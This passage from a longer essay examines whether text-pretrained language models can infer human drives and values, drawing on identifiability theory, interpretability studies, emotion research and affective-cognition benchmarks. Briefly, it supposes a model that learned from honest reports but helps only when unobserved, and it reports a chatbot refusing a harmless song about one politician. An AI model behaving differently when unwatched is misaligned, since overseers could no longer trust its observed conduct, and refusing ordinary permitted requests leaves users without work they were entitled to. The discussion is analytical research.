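The proof takes one line and is described in the paper as trivial. Let p be the planner that produces the observed behavior π whatever reward function it receives, so that π is compatible with every reward function. For example, a woman who has volunteered at a hospice for twenty years may care about the dying, but her behavior is also consistent with loving money and being extremely bad at pursuing it.

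More observation doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes the observer knows π perfectly. Similarly, even if a base model predicted text perfectly, nothing in its training would favor one account of the writers' motives over another that predicted the same words.

The obvious reply is to choose the simplest account. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and they find that three absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits:

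- The person wants nothing and would behave the same way whatever they wanted.
- The person wants, at each moment, to do exactly what they do. The reward is 1 for that action and 0 for every other, and the person always takes the highest reward on offer.
- The person wants, at each moment, to avoid doing what they do, and always takes the lowest reward on offer.

A programmer needs only a description of π and a few extra lines to write down any of these pairs. Any pair that fits must also contain enough information to generate π, so no pair can be much shorter. Simplicity can't determine whether people want the things they pursue or want to avoid them, either. We can reverse both parts of a sensible pair (p, R), where the reversed planner −p treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. Reversing both parts adds almost nothing to the program, so an account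 on which people hate everything they seem to love, and always act against their own wants, is about as simple as the sensible one.

The theorem is beyond dispute, but the results about simplicity depend on a reasonable choice of programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture but do not prove that the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones. They support this with examples such as anchoring, a bias in which irrelevant numbers affect people's judgments. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. A full account of their wants and mistakes would have to explain, among much else, why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

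People nonetheless judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions and see "no reason for despair", since a few might be enough to infer the rest from data. If Byrnes is right that people model a friend's misery with the same circuits as their own feelings, some of these assumptions may be inborn.

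Text is also full of the resulting judgments. Novels and advice columns often explain that someone wanted to leave but was too frightened, or bought a boat to impress a brother. A model can learn to make these judgments as people do, and the absurd accounts contradict them. A developer who treats the judgments as evidence of what people want must still assume that they are mostly right. That assumption is much weaker than a complete theory of human irrationality, but it isn't safe. Armstrong and Mindermann note that Americans and Indians have explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, and that even the order of survey questions can change what people say about their own values.

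Researchers can also test the link between wants and behavior directly. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behavior on tasks where the reward is known, learning how the two are related, and inferring unknown rewards from new behavior. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that any model of human behavior will be free of error. They cite experiments in which a wrong model of behavior led to large errors in the inferred reward and a better model reduced them. They also note that imitating behavior doesn't require knowing the motives behind it, so a machine could write consoling letters as people do without knowing why people write them.

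### Helping when nobody is watching

A small example shows how much can depend on what a reader knows about the writers. Suppose that people of type A help others because they care, and that they help 90 percent of the time when nobody is watching. People of type B want approval and help only 20 percent of the time when unwatched. Anyone who helped says so. Anyone who didn't help still says that they did with probability q. If h is the rate of helping, the chance that a person reports having helped is

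h + (1 − h) × q.

A reader sees only these reports and wants to know which type wrote them. The standard measure of how much a report tells the reader is the average logarithm, in base 2, of how much likelier the report is under A than under B. When A is true and everyone is honest, this comes to

0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.2) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.8) ≈ 1.65 bits.

Ten bits multiply the odds in favor of A by about a thousand, so some 6 honest reports are enough for a confident verdict. Lying makes the two types sound more alike:

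| q | A reports helping | B reports helping | Bits per report | Reports needed for 10 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 20% | 1.65 | about 6 |
| 0.5 | 95% | 60% | 0.48 | about 21 |
| 0.9 | 99% | 92% | 0.075 | about 134 |

Even at q = 0.9 the problem is only one of quantity, and 134 reports are very little beside trillions of tokens.

If the reader doesn't know q, the share of failures that people lie about, the reports may not show which type wrote them. Type A people, who help 90 percent of the time, report helping 99 percent of the time if q = 0.9. Type B people, who help 20 percent of the time, report the same rate if q = 0.9875, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9875 = 0.99. Collecting more reports doesn't help, because both descriptions fit them equally well. Even if type A people never lie, they report helping 90 percent of the time, as do type B people who lie about 87.5 percent of their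 failures. A rate below 90 percent would rule out type A, but the reports can never rule out type B in favor of type A, because type B can produce any rate that type A can. If a machine learned from type A people's reports but settled on type B, it would write the same reports as a machine that settled on type A, but it would usually not help when alone.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a result with the same mathematical form about people who misperceive outcomes. In its setup, a user chooses repeatedly among options that pay off with unknown probabilities, like slot machines. Suppose a fixed bias makes half of all losses look like wins. A machine that pays off 50 percent of the time then seems to pay off 75 percent of the time, and the user plays exactly as an unbiased person would on a machine that really paid off that often. An observer who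 sees only the choices learns nothing about which of the two is playing, however long they watch.

Intervening sometimes helps, as with confirmation bias, which distorts how a user interprets outcomes to fit what they already believe. Biechy and colleagues show that an observer can expose this bias by making a favored option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a biased user who was confident enough at the start keeps choosing it. It is not yet known whether watching alone could reveal this kind of bias.

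Pretraining can't intervene on anyone, but text includes what other people learned by intervening or by witnessing behavior by chance. In the helping example, a report from a trusted witness provides the full 1.65 bits whatever q is. That is as much as 22 of the writers' own reports provide at q = 0.9, and about 6 such witnesses would separate A from B even if q were unknown. Opponents of the argument therefore reply that varied text narrows the possible accounts of people's motives. The reader still has to assume that the witnesses are reliable, so Armstrong and Mindermann's point applies to them as well. But a proof that two accounts can do equally well doesn't show how often they still do when diaries, court records and complaints from former spouses all describe the same people.

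## The reply that text records what the drives produce

Someone who hasn't slept for three nights writes shorter diary entries and ruder emails, and may tell an anonymous forum that their marriage is over. A reader who knows about the lost sleep will predict all of this better than one who doesn't. Defenders of pretraining argue that human drives in general affect writing of all kinds, so a network that becomes good enough at predicting the writing must represent the drives, or something equally useful for predicting it.

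Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the general point: "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced it. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) quotes this remark and describes it as a natural intuition but not a formal one. Still, the mechanism behind it is fairly simple.

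### How a lower loss rewards tracking hidden causes

Suppose half the letters in an archive come from people who are angry with the person they are writing to. Angry writers sign off with "Regards" 90 percent of the time and with "Love" otherwise, and everyone else does the reverse. A model that ignores anger can do no better than give each closing a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69 on that word. If the model knows who is angry, its average loss is

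−(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33.

Training favors any internal quantity that detects anger from earlier signs, such as clipped sentences or a missing joke, even if none of the letters mentions anger. The same quantity will also help predict many other words. Hunger, fear and loneliness should work the same way wherever they change what people write, but the benefit of detecting them depends on how much they change it. If angry people wrote "Regards" 51 percent of the time and everyone else 49 percent, knowing about the anger would reduce the average loss on that word by only 0.0002 nats, and training might never learn to detect it.

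Shai and colleagues tested the mechanism on artificial data, for which they knew the hidden cause exactly. Their source had three hidden states and produced a string of As, Bs and Cs, with probabilities that depended on its current state. An ideal predictor sees only the letters, so it has to hold a probability for each state and update all three after every letter:

new belief in state j ∝ Σ over states i of (old belief in i × chance of emitting this letter and moving from i to j)

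The beliefs that can arise this way form a fractal when plotted as points. The researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, solely to predict the next letter. They found the same fractal in a two-dimensional slice of its internal activity.

In another of their tests, many different beliefs implied the same prediction for the next letter, but the network still represented them differently. Distances between its internal states closely matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95), and matched distances between next-letter predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). A language model might likewise represent a writer's anger during a sentence that a calm person would have finished the same way, because the anger will affect what the writer says later.

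Real writers are more complicated than a source with three states. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes people as forming an intention to communicate from their beliefs and desires, then producing words from that intention. A corpus contains only the words. To show that a network can infer facts about an author from the words, Andreas generated a toy encyclopedia of 10,000 articles by three types of author. One type believed one set of statements, another believed a different set, and the third believed everything. No article named its author's type, but after training, a linear readout of the network's state at the fifth token identified the type with 98 percent accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for one type, 89 percent of the statements it generated were ones that type believes, so the representation was affecting the output.

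Andreas's closest example to a drive is a network that Radford and colleagues trained on 82 million Amazon reviews in 2017, without the star ratings. A single unit in the network predicted whether a rating was good or bad with 92 percent accuracy, and fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write praise or complaints. This is an easy case because people write reviews to express an attitude, which shows in nearly every sentence, whereas few people write to express hunger. Andreas mentions emotion only in a footnote, as one of the other hidden variables behind real text.

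### Predictors and imitators

A model of human text could know more about human motives than the writers did, because predicting text can be harder than writing it. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) explains why in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. Somewhere on the internet there is probably a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the two primes. Whoever made the list only had to multiply, but to predict the primes, a model would have to factor the product, which is far harder for large numbers. Similarly, he says, a person makes mistakes without trying, but an actress who plays that person has to work out which mistakes they would make.

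People can't inspect their drives, but those drives still shape what they write. Someone may write a sour review of a friend's novel out of envy without realizing that they are envious. Detecting the envy helps a model predict the review, whether or not the writer could have detected it.

Yudkowsky goes further and calls the training task harder than being a human. Several readers objected. One pointed out that the comparison means little without a standard for how well the predictor must do, since no real system can predict perfectly. Another complained that the post describes what training rewards but draws a conclusion about what the trained network is. Yudkowsky's own example supports them, because he accepts that the model won't succeed in factoring large numbers, even though doing so would lower its loss. The argument therefore establishes that training on the text rewards modeling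 people's motives, including motives the writers don't recognize in themselves. It doesn't establish how well a particular network will model them, and a network may stop improving once a simple shortcut captures most of the possible reduction in loss.

### Why variety helps

Shortcuts that work for one kind of text often fail for another. A man on trial for stealing food has reason to exaggerate his hunger, and the shopkeeper has reason to downplay it. A dieter may admit a binge on an anonymous forum but hide it from her doctor, whose notes still record her weight. Novelists can give characters motives that nobody would admit to having. Diarists have less reason to impress anyone, but they may be deceiving themselves.

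Hunger grows with the time since the last meal, makes food more attractive and shortens tempers. A model that learns this single account can use it to help predict text from trials, forums, clinics and novels, once it also learns how each kind of writer slants things. Otherwise, it has to learn the effects of hunger separately for each kind of text. The variety also helps to narrow down what people want, because a famine, a religious fast and a hospital ward are very different environments for the same drive. Witnesses' accounts help too, as in the example of people who say they help others when nobody is watching.

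The traces can be indirect. Language models represent the months of the year as a circle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple models, which learn only from which words appear near each other, still form this circle when every sentence that mentions two months together is removed from the text. The time of year affects the use of so many other words that they preserve its structure. By analogy, a model might learn a good deal about envy from a corpus in which nobody admits to it. But the calendar is unusually regular, because how often two months appear together depends mainly on how far apart they are, and there is no reason to expect the same regularity from envy.

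Neuman and Coleman call a trained model a condensate of human symbolic behavior, meaning a compressed statistical record of how people argue, justify themselves and tell stories. Each answer is only a sample from that record. They borrow the comparison with compression from the writer Ted Chiang, who called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web. The comparison is almost literal, since a model with a lower loss can store the same text in fewer bits. A compact description of what anger does to people takes less space than a separate record of every angry letter, which is the hidden-cause argument again. But a blurry copy also loses what is rare, and the software developers use to clean web text can remove whole varieties of a language before training begins. More varied sources cannot supply what every kind of writer leaves out. Neuman and Coleman also doubt that models supply causal explanations,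 and say that models are poor at distinguishing explanation from correlation.

### What text preserved about color, sound and taste

The senses provide a partial test of this reply. Inborn machinery shapes how similar two colors look, and hardly anyone writes those similarities down. If models trained on text still recover the similarities, then text can carry the effects of machinery that its writers never describe.

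In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested whether three language models arrange the 18 most common color terms in a way that matches how people see the colors. They used 330 color chips that 51 English speakers had named, and placed them in CIELAB, a color space in which distance approximates how different two colors look to people. For the best layer of one model, BERT, the rank correlation was 0.26, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match, which is modest but unlikely to be chance. A linear map from the model's representations to the color space did much better. The share of the variation it explained was up to 0.76 higher than when the researchers shuffled the colors. Simple counts of neighboring words scored about 0.7 on the same measure, so much of the structure can be recovered just from which words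 appear near each other.

Larger versions of BERT matched the color space better than smaller ones. Color terms that appear in more varied grammatical contexts also matched it better, while terms that often occur in fixed phrases such as "Red Army" and "Black Death" matched it worse. This is some evidence that variety helps, although it concerns variety in grammar, not in kinds of text such as diaries and court records.

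In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) ask how much visitors to a planet could reconstruct of its vanished inhabitants' perceptual world if only a huge archive of text remained. To test a version of this, they gave three GPT models written descriptions of pairs of stimuli, such as the frequencies of two tones, and asked them to rate how similar the stimuli were. The best correlations with people's ratings were 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness, 0.84 for color, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre. The consonant result is better than it looks, because two halves of the human group correlated with each other at only 0.63.

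Memorization can't explain all of this, because the human data on pitch and consonants were new, and shifting the tones slightly off the standard musical notes didn't hurt the predictions. GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, but its lead over the older models was no larger for color than for pitch. It also did about as well with color names (0.79) as with pictures of the colors (0.77).

Later studies of the internal representations of newer models had mixed results. In *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, Singh and Chopra (2026) found that models' representations of color, pitch, taste and emotion were arranged similarly to people's. These arrangements typically formed in the middle layers and faded towards the output. The arrangement for emotion lasted longest and matched the usual dimensions of valence and arousal. Singh and Chopra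 warn that a similar arrangement isn't evidence of humanlike perception.

Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, are more skeptical. Most of their scores for people's color descriptions were below 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match with CIELAB, and scores fell by about 80 percent between the best layer and the last. Some of the descriptions, such as "brass quartet", would give a human reader little idea of the color either. Descriptions with a basic color word scored three to four times higher than the rest, and a simple classifier using the sixth layer of one model still distinguished warm colors from cool ones 96.7 percent of the time. Loyola and colleagues conclude that models learn the structure of how languages name colors, which overlaps only partly with how colors look. If that carries over to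 the drives, how accurately a model represents hunger will depend on how carefully people describe it.

Facts about the body may also be harder to recover from text than facts about color. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) mentions work in which text-only models matched people's ratings of words best on properties unrelated to sensing or moving. Even for color, a model could reproduce every human judgment of similarity without containing anything like the three kinds of cone cell in the eye that those judgments depend on.

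### Predicting the outputs without modeling the drive

A model can predict well without learning the underlying cause. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on planetary orbits simulated with Newton's law of gravitation until it could predict the paths of planets in solar systems it had never seen. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, which should be easy for a network that already uses something like Newton's law. The predicted forces were inaccurate, and the law that best described them made no physical sense and changed with the sample of solar systems. The model seemed to rely on a patchwork of rules that happened to work for orbits.

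*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that the outcome depends on how much history the network sees. With 100 past positions, it fitted ellipses, as Kepler did before Newton's theory of gravity. With two, it computed forces. Two positions give a planet's speed and direction, which Newton's laws need, but are too few to fit an ellipse. A language model partway through a long diary also has plenty of history, and may predict the next page well from the writer's habits without modeling what hunger does.

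Text has some advantages over simulated orbits as training data. Nothing in the simulations interfered with gravity, whereas people write about fasting, pregnancy, brain injury and drug withdrawal, which disturb the drives in different ways. Textbooks also explain the physiology of hunger, so a language model can learn it like any other subject. It can't learn the social drives this way, because nobody has established how they work. A model might also state the physiology correctly but not use it when predicting the text of a diary.

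Andreas also acknowledges that networks learning hidden variables without labels often settle on the wrong ones, and that sometimes several sets fit equally well. In the related problem of learning grammar from raw sentences, a few dozen labeled examples helped a great deal. Explanations of motives in novels and advice columns could also serve as labels, to the extent that they are accurate.

Weight-loss drugs that dull the appetite would make a good test. Researchers could train a model only on text from before these drugs existed, give it a description of what the drugs do in the body, and compare its predictions with what users later wrote about meals, parties and boredom. A model that had learned how appetite works should predict much of this correctly, and more than one that had only learned a catalog of recorded reactions.

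Modeling appetite, even perfectly, wouldn't make a network hungry. Yudkowsky's actress can play someone's mistakes without being prone to them, and he adds that people don't predict how a flint will chip by behaving like flint. He expects a predictor to think differently from the people it predicts because its task is different. The argument that a network learns detailed models of human motives therefore gives no reason to expect the network to have those motives. The unit in the review-writing network did control what the network wrote, but it could be set to praise or contempt equally easily. Which one the network wrote depended on whose review it was continuing.

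The reply is strongest for human reactions. It explains how a model could learn what people feel and do in the many conditions they write about, including reactions the writers themselves didn't understand. The argument adds little for verdicts and norms, because people state them openly. It gives only partial support for the claim that models learn the drive machinery. Models probably track quantities such as how angry a writer is, but it is an open question whether they also learn the rules by which anger builds, fades and responds to conditions nobody has described. The hidden-cause argument does not address whether any of this would govern a model's own actions.

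## The view that human values are mostly made of language

If human values consist mainly of something other than innate drives, it matters less whether a model can reconstruct those drives from text. Beren Millidge, who has studied both neuroscience and machine learning, accepts much of Byrnes's picture of the brain but thinks Byrnes looks for values in the wrong part of it. In *The computational anatomy of human values* (2023), he argues that most of the values anyone would want to give a machine are concepts that people absorb from language and culture. He thinks innate drives help make these concepts motivating but are only loosely connected to them. He warns that his neuroscience is speculative and almost certainly wrong in many details.

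### How a concept becomes a value

Millidge compares the language areas of the cortex to a language model. Both learn by prediction from roughly the same material, so he expects them to form similar concepts. A language model represents a concept as a list of numbers, which we can think of as a point in a space where related concepts lie close together. He thinks the cortex does something similar, with "honesty" near "trust" and a long way from "fraud". In his account, honesty becomes a value as follows:

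1. People talk about values constantly, and parents teach them on purpose. A child who learns to predict all this talk forms a clear concept of honesty and can tell which acts people will call honest. So far this is only knowledge.
2. The brain's reward system already responds to praise and to words such as "good" and "right". Because adults keep connecting honesty with these, the child begins to find honesty itself rewarding.
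3. The reward spreads to concepts that lie close to honesty.
4. The prefrontal cortex uses the concept to plan. Someone who asks themselves "what should I do?" gets an answer much as a language model completes a prompt, and with repetition this becomes a habit of thought.

A little geometry shows how the third step could work. Let each concept be an arrow of length 1, and suppose the reward system has learned a value for concept X only. In the simplest linear model, it then gives another concept Y the value

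value of Y = value of X × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two arrows. Take someone who gives protecting forests a value of 10 and has never thought about nuclear power. If opposing nuclear power lies at 84 degrees to protecting forests, it gets a value of about 1. After years of seeing both causes on the same placards, the angle might shrink to 53 degrees, and the value would rise to 6, although nobody has ever rewarded this person for opposing nuclear power. Millidge thinks this is how ideologies come to bundle positions that have no logical connection, and how propaganda works.

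He also has to explain why such concepts would guide anyone who has drives as strong as hunger. He answers that these drives, though strong, are often inactive. A starving person plans how to get food, but someone with a full fridge gets little guidance from hunger and instead does what their culture expects of a person in their position. People should therefore follow cultural roles closely when they are comfortable and abandon them when the roles threaten their basic needs.

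The cortex may even be able to change the rewards. People fear a real snake more than a photograph of one, which Millidge attributes to the cortex overriding a cruder fear response to the photograph. He suggests the cortex could similarly produce a reward for living up to a concept and use it to train the rest of the brain.

This view would explain why people hold contradictory values, why a book can change them, and why a committed vegetarian sometimes eats bacon. But several theories can explain these familiar facts. Byrnes's Approval Reward also predicts that people will adopt their neighbors' values and sometimes fail to live up to them.

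### Emotions as learned concepts

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion gives Millidge's view some support. In *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields*, Barrett and Lida explain that the brain constantly predicts what will happen next by drawing on past events that resemble the present. If a pounding heart and a raised voice resemble what the person has learned to group as anger, the brain makes the present event an instance of anger. The pounding heart has no emotional meaning of its own. People learn these groupings from their culture, with a good deal of help from words.

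Much of the evidence is about how much a single emotion varies. An angry person may scowl, cry, freeze or laugh, and Barrett and Lida cite studies that found similar variety in heart activity and in the brain. Frightened rats avoid a dangerous place if they can move around, freeze if they can't, and kick bedding at a threat or bite it if the threat is certain and they can't escape. Different circuits support these behaviors, and rats even use different circuits to defend against a cat and against another rat. In people, according to *Understanding Emotions*, imaging studies that tried to locate anger, happiness, sadness and disgust in the brain got widely differing results. Emotional meanings can also be learned quickly, and young children have learned new ones for facial movements in as little as 12 minutes.

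If emotions depend on learned concepts, text might contain much more of people's emotional lives than talk of inborn drives suggests. But Barrett's theory supports Millidge less than this implies, because she thinks psychological meaning is rooted in the brain's regulation of the body. A concept of fear, for example, is partly a plan for regulating the heart, lungs and muscles. Doyle and Lindquist (2017) add that constructionists think all cultures share basic feelings that vary in valence and arousal. On this view, language organizes bodily feelings, and a system trained only on text would learn how they are organized but would not have them.

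### Social skills as learned gadgets

Another psychologist, Cecilia Heyes, argues in her book *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) that culture supplies some of the mental machinery people think with, as well as the content. Gerrans (2023), in *Cecelia Heyes's Cognitive Gadgets*, calls reading the model case. Reading is too recent and depends too much on schooling to be inborn, yet skilled readers have a specialized brain circuit for it, of the kind evolution might have built in. A general ability to learn associations, given enough structured teaching, must have built the circuit.

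Heyes extends this to imitation. Newborns stick out their tongues at someone doing the same, and psychologists long took this as proof of an inborn ability to imitate. The most thorough controlled study found no evidence of such an ability. Babies stick out their tongues when excited, and a nearby face with its tongue out excites them. Heyes's own experiments suggest that people learn to respond to a movement with a different one about as easily as they learn to copy it, which would be surprising if copying were built in.

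Heyes makes a similar case for mindreading, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. Children hear adults talk about thoughts and wishes all day, in sentences such as "she thinks the bear is in the box", and Heyes argues that this talk teaches them that people have thoughts. The main difficulty is that infants and chimpanzees look towards the place where someone last saw an object, even after the object has moved in that person's absence. This could mean they already know what the person believes. Heyes replies that they have merely associated the person with the place. Gerrans finds her overall case persuasive but notes that this reply has to be tested experiment by experiment.

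Language models give her position some indirect support. They have no inborn module for mindreading, yet Gerrans cites a study in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, passed classic mindreading tests as often as seven-year-olds did. So a general learner can acquire at least the ability to answer such test questions from text, with some help from post-training.

But Heyes still relies on inborn motivation. *The cultural evolution of teaching* describes her "genetic starter kit", which includes greater tolerance of other people, more attention to them, and the motivation to learn from them. She also mostly explains skills. A con artist needs to read minds at least as well as a nurse does, so even if everyone learns mindreading from language, it doesn't follow that they learn kindness the same way.

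### What a text-trained model would be missing

If human values are made mostly of language, text contains almost all of the norms and reasons, and much of how people react. Text may leave out the mechanisms behind human drives, but on this view those mechanisms mainly served to make value concepts motivating, and a developer could make them motivating for a model in some other way. Millidge expects models to learn good value concepts by default from pretraining on human data, and to learn better ones as they get larger. He is unsure whether reinforcement learning can reliably get a model to pursue those concepts.

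Millidge gave an example from early 2023, when ChatGPT would write a heroic song about Joe Biden but refused to write one about Donald Trump. He doubted that raters had ever judged such songs, and suspected that approval had spread along associations the model already had, as with forests and nuclear power. This was a guess, since OpenAI had not published its ratings. If he was right, approval had also spread where developers may not have wanted it.

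Millidge even sees an advantage in the missing drives. People's drives often conflict with the values they profess, whereas a machine without those drives could "truly be as we say, not as we do". Whether that counts as copying human values depends on which values matter. Someone who mainly wants machines to be honest and fair would find very little missing, but someone who thinks the tenderness a parent feels is itself part of what people value would find much more missing.

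The word "linguistic" is also a problem. Byrnes objected, in a comment on the essay, that people value things they struggle to put into words and that some people have little inner speech. Millidge replied that he meant abstract concepts in the cortex, which mostly line up with language. This reply reasonably defends his theory of the brain, but it weakens the conclusion about text. A value that people hold as an abstract concept but can't articulate may hardly appear in what they write.

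### Whether the drives only start the process

Byrnes mainly objected that comfortable people still have strong drives. Someone who is warm and well fed still cares what their friends think, and Byrnes puts impressing friends in the same category as eating when hungry. Millidge agreed that status is directly rewarding, but answered that what earns status depends on the local culture, so the same drive leads to very different behavior in different places.

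That is true, but it means the drives do more than start the process. People hear about far more values than they adopt, and they are more likely to adopt those that fit something they already want. Millidge himself said in the same discussion that drives shape the environment in which values compete. Drives may also sustain a value after someone adopts it. For example, people who fast for a month usually belong to a community that admires fasting, so Approval Reward may be helping them, even though overriding hunger for the sake of a concept looks like good evidence for Millidge's view.

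Another commenter worried that the values people put into words may be those that spread best, whether or not they are good for anyone. A slogan can appeal to someone's compassion and direct most of it into repeating the slogan. A model trained on text would then learn the slogan very well and the compassion less well.

One good reply is that a machine could copy the values people have now without copying whatever selected them, just as someone can learn English without repeating its history. Another is that learned ends can outlast the reward that created them, as with the rats that still worked for a cue after they no longer wanted the sugar. But neither reply explains how values change. People's values will shift as their circumstances do, and if drives influence the direction of that shift, a model that has only the present concepts may fail to predict what people would come to value.

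### The dispute over basic emotions

Many emotion researchers reject Barrett's theory. Paul Ekman argued that people everywhere share a small set of basic emotions with characteristic facial expressions. Jaak Panksepp, who helped found affective neuroscience, traced emotions such as fear, rage and care to inborn systems deep in the brain that people share with other mammals.

*Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression* (Adolphs, 2026) reviews more recent evidence for such circuits. In the mouse circuit that responds to a bird overhead, activity builds up in a region called the superior colliculus. Another region, the periaqueductal gray, responds to that activity by making the mouse freeze or run, depending on whether there is shelter nearby. This response doesn't seem to require a learned concept of danger.

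Adolphs thinks Barrett has explained people's concepts of emotions but not the emotional states themselves. His best example is S.M., a woman with complete damage to the amygdala on both sides of her brain. She handled snakes and spiders and did not learn to fear a cue that came before something unpleasant. She could still describe what frightens people and how they behave when frightened. He says a large language model would have just what she had. Barrett and Lida cite evidence that brains can produce fear in more than one way, so damage to one structure may not settle where fear comes from. But S.M. is still a problem for anyone who thinks the concept is most of what matters, because her concept of fear was intact and did not make her avoid the snakes.

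Studies of faces have not resolved the dispute, for reasons Byrnes explains in *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*. Ekman told the Fore of Papua New Guinea a story about an emotion and asked which photograph matched it. In that test, any result better than guessing shows that expressions aren't arbitrary conventions. Barrett's group had the Himba of Namibia sort photographs into piles however they liked, and took anything other than one pile for each basic emotion to show that the Western categories aren't universal. Because the link between situations and expressions is real but imperfect, both sides could say the results supported them. Byrnes proposes that the steering subsystem produces inborn reactions, such as laughing and vomiting, while the cortex learns concepts like "anger".

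Van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger proposed a different compromise in *Perspectives on Psychological Science* (2025), in which basic emotion theory explains states of the body and Barrett's theory explains the feelings that arise from them. In *The Theory of Constructed Emotion* (2025), Barrett, Atzil and colleagues replied that this misrepresents her theory and that the two theories are "intrinsically irreconcilable". *Beyond Right and Wrong: Fostering Connection in Emotion Theory Debates* (2025) maintains that the theories answer different questions and can complement each other.

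Millidge's view doesn't depend much on which side is right about whether fear has a dedicated inborn circuit, because both sides give the body an essential part in fear. If Barrett is right, people learn to sort their feelings into the categories their language suggests, but it doesn't follow that a system without a body has any feelings to sort.

### From concept to motive

Even a perfect concept of honesty may have no effect on what someone does. Byrnes quotes an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, who intends to study Swahili but doesn't, because he enjoys the thought of studying it but not the studying itself. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* makes the related criticism that Barrett's theory isn't based on rewards and punishers, which in Edmund Rolls's rival theory produce emotions and give actions their goals.

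Millidge can answer that he never said concepts motivate by themselves. In his account the reward system has to make them motivating, and reinforcement learning could do this in a machine without hunger or pain. This is a good answer, but it means that pretraining supplies only part of a value. He also accepts that a language model tends to continue in whatever role its prompt sets up, and that it needs a good picture of the hero to write the hero's evil opposite. A model can therefore use the same knowledge of honesty to portray an honest character or a skilled liar.

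The view requires that culture matter more than drives in determining people's values. If it does, people with unusual drives who grew up in an ordinary culture should have fairly ordinary values, and psychopathy seems to be a counterexample. The view also requires that a machine be able to keep a value without the drives that may sustain it in people. Suppose developers reward a model for honesty until it behaves honestly in training. If it stays honest in situations nobody rated, including ones where a lie would be useful and undetected, Millidge would have strong evidence that the human drives aren't needed. If it becomes less honest there, the drives may matter more than he thought, although the developers might also have chosen the wrong rewards.

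## How well models predict what people feel

Researchers can test whether models predict people's feelings by giving the same story to people and to a model and comparing the answers. This is much easier than testing whether a machine could keep a human value without human drives. Adolphs thinks that a language model, like his patient S.M., has a good concept of fear but does not feel it. These tests measure how good such concepts are. They are also the first point on which evidence can distinguish between the views about pretraining, because the predictions should fail somewhere if text leaves out too much about human reactions.

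### How the tests work

Most of the tests build on appraisal theories, which hold that an emotion depends more on how a person judges an event than on the event itself. These judgments, or appraisals, include whether the event helps the person's goals, whether they expected it, who caused it and whether they can do anything about it. *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective* (Tak and Gratch, 2024) gives the example of an event that blocks someone's goals, which tends to produce anger if the person feels in control and sadness if they feel powerless.

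Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models*, built their test as follows:

1. They had a language model fill in templates for 20 background stories. In one of them, Amy is applying to a state college and a private one.
2. They varied which college Amy wants, whether she thinks she can influence the decision, and which college accepts her. This gives eight versions of the story.
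3. Each question leaves out one fact. It may ask what Amy feels, or give her feeling and ask which college she wanted.
4. They put the questions to 567 people, with about 20 answers per question, and to three models of the time.

The study then compared how often the models and individual people agreed with the majority. In one set of stories, people choosing among four emotions agreed with the majority of the others 64 percent of the time. Claude 3.5 did so 62 percent of the time, and guessing would give 25 percent. Claude did better than people at judging whether a character felt in control (87 versus 73 percent) and worse at judging whether a character felt safe (61 versus 70 percent).

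A model can outscore people on this measure by always giving the most common answer. Suppose 70 percent of people say that Amy feels disappointed and 30 percent say that she feels frustrated. A model that always answers "disappointed" scores 100 percent, while people average 70 percent. The higher score doesn't show that the model understands Amy better than the people who answered "frustrated" do.

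Human answers are essential because appraisal theory is a poor substitute for them. In the stories about safety and surprise, the emotion predicted by the theory matched people's answers only 41 percent of the time, whereas people agreed with the majority 69 percent of the time. For *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, Yeo and Jaidka (2025) wrote 432 vignettes about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying the other, and took the correct answers from theory. Four small models chose the expected emotion out of six between 52 and 58 percent of the time, well above the 17 percent expected from guessing. But because theory often differs from people's answers, we can't tell without human raters how many of the models' other answers were mistakes.

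Yeo and Jaidka also found that when a vignette said a character considered the result unfair, some models, such as Gemma, rated the character's anger high regardless of what had happened in the game. This looks more like a learned link between unfairness and anger than reasoning about what the result meant for that character.

### Observers and the people who had the feelings

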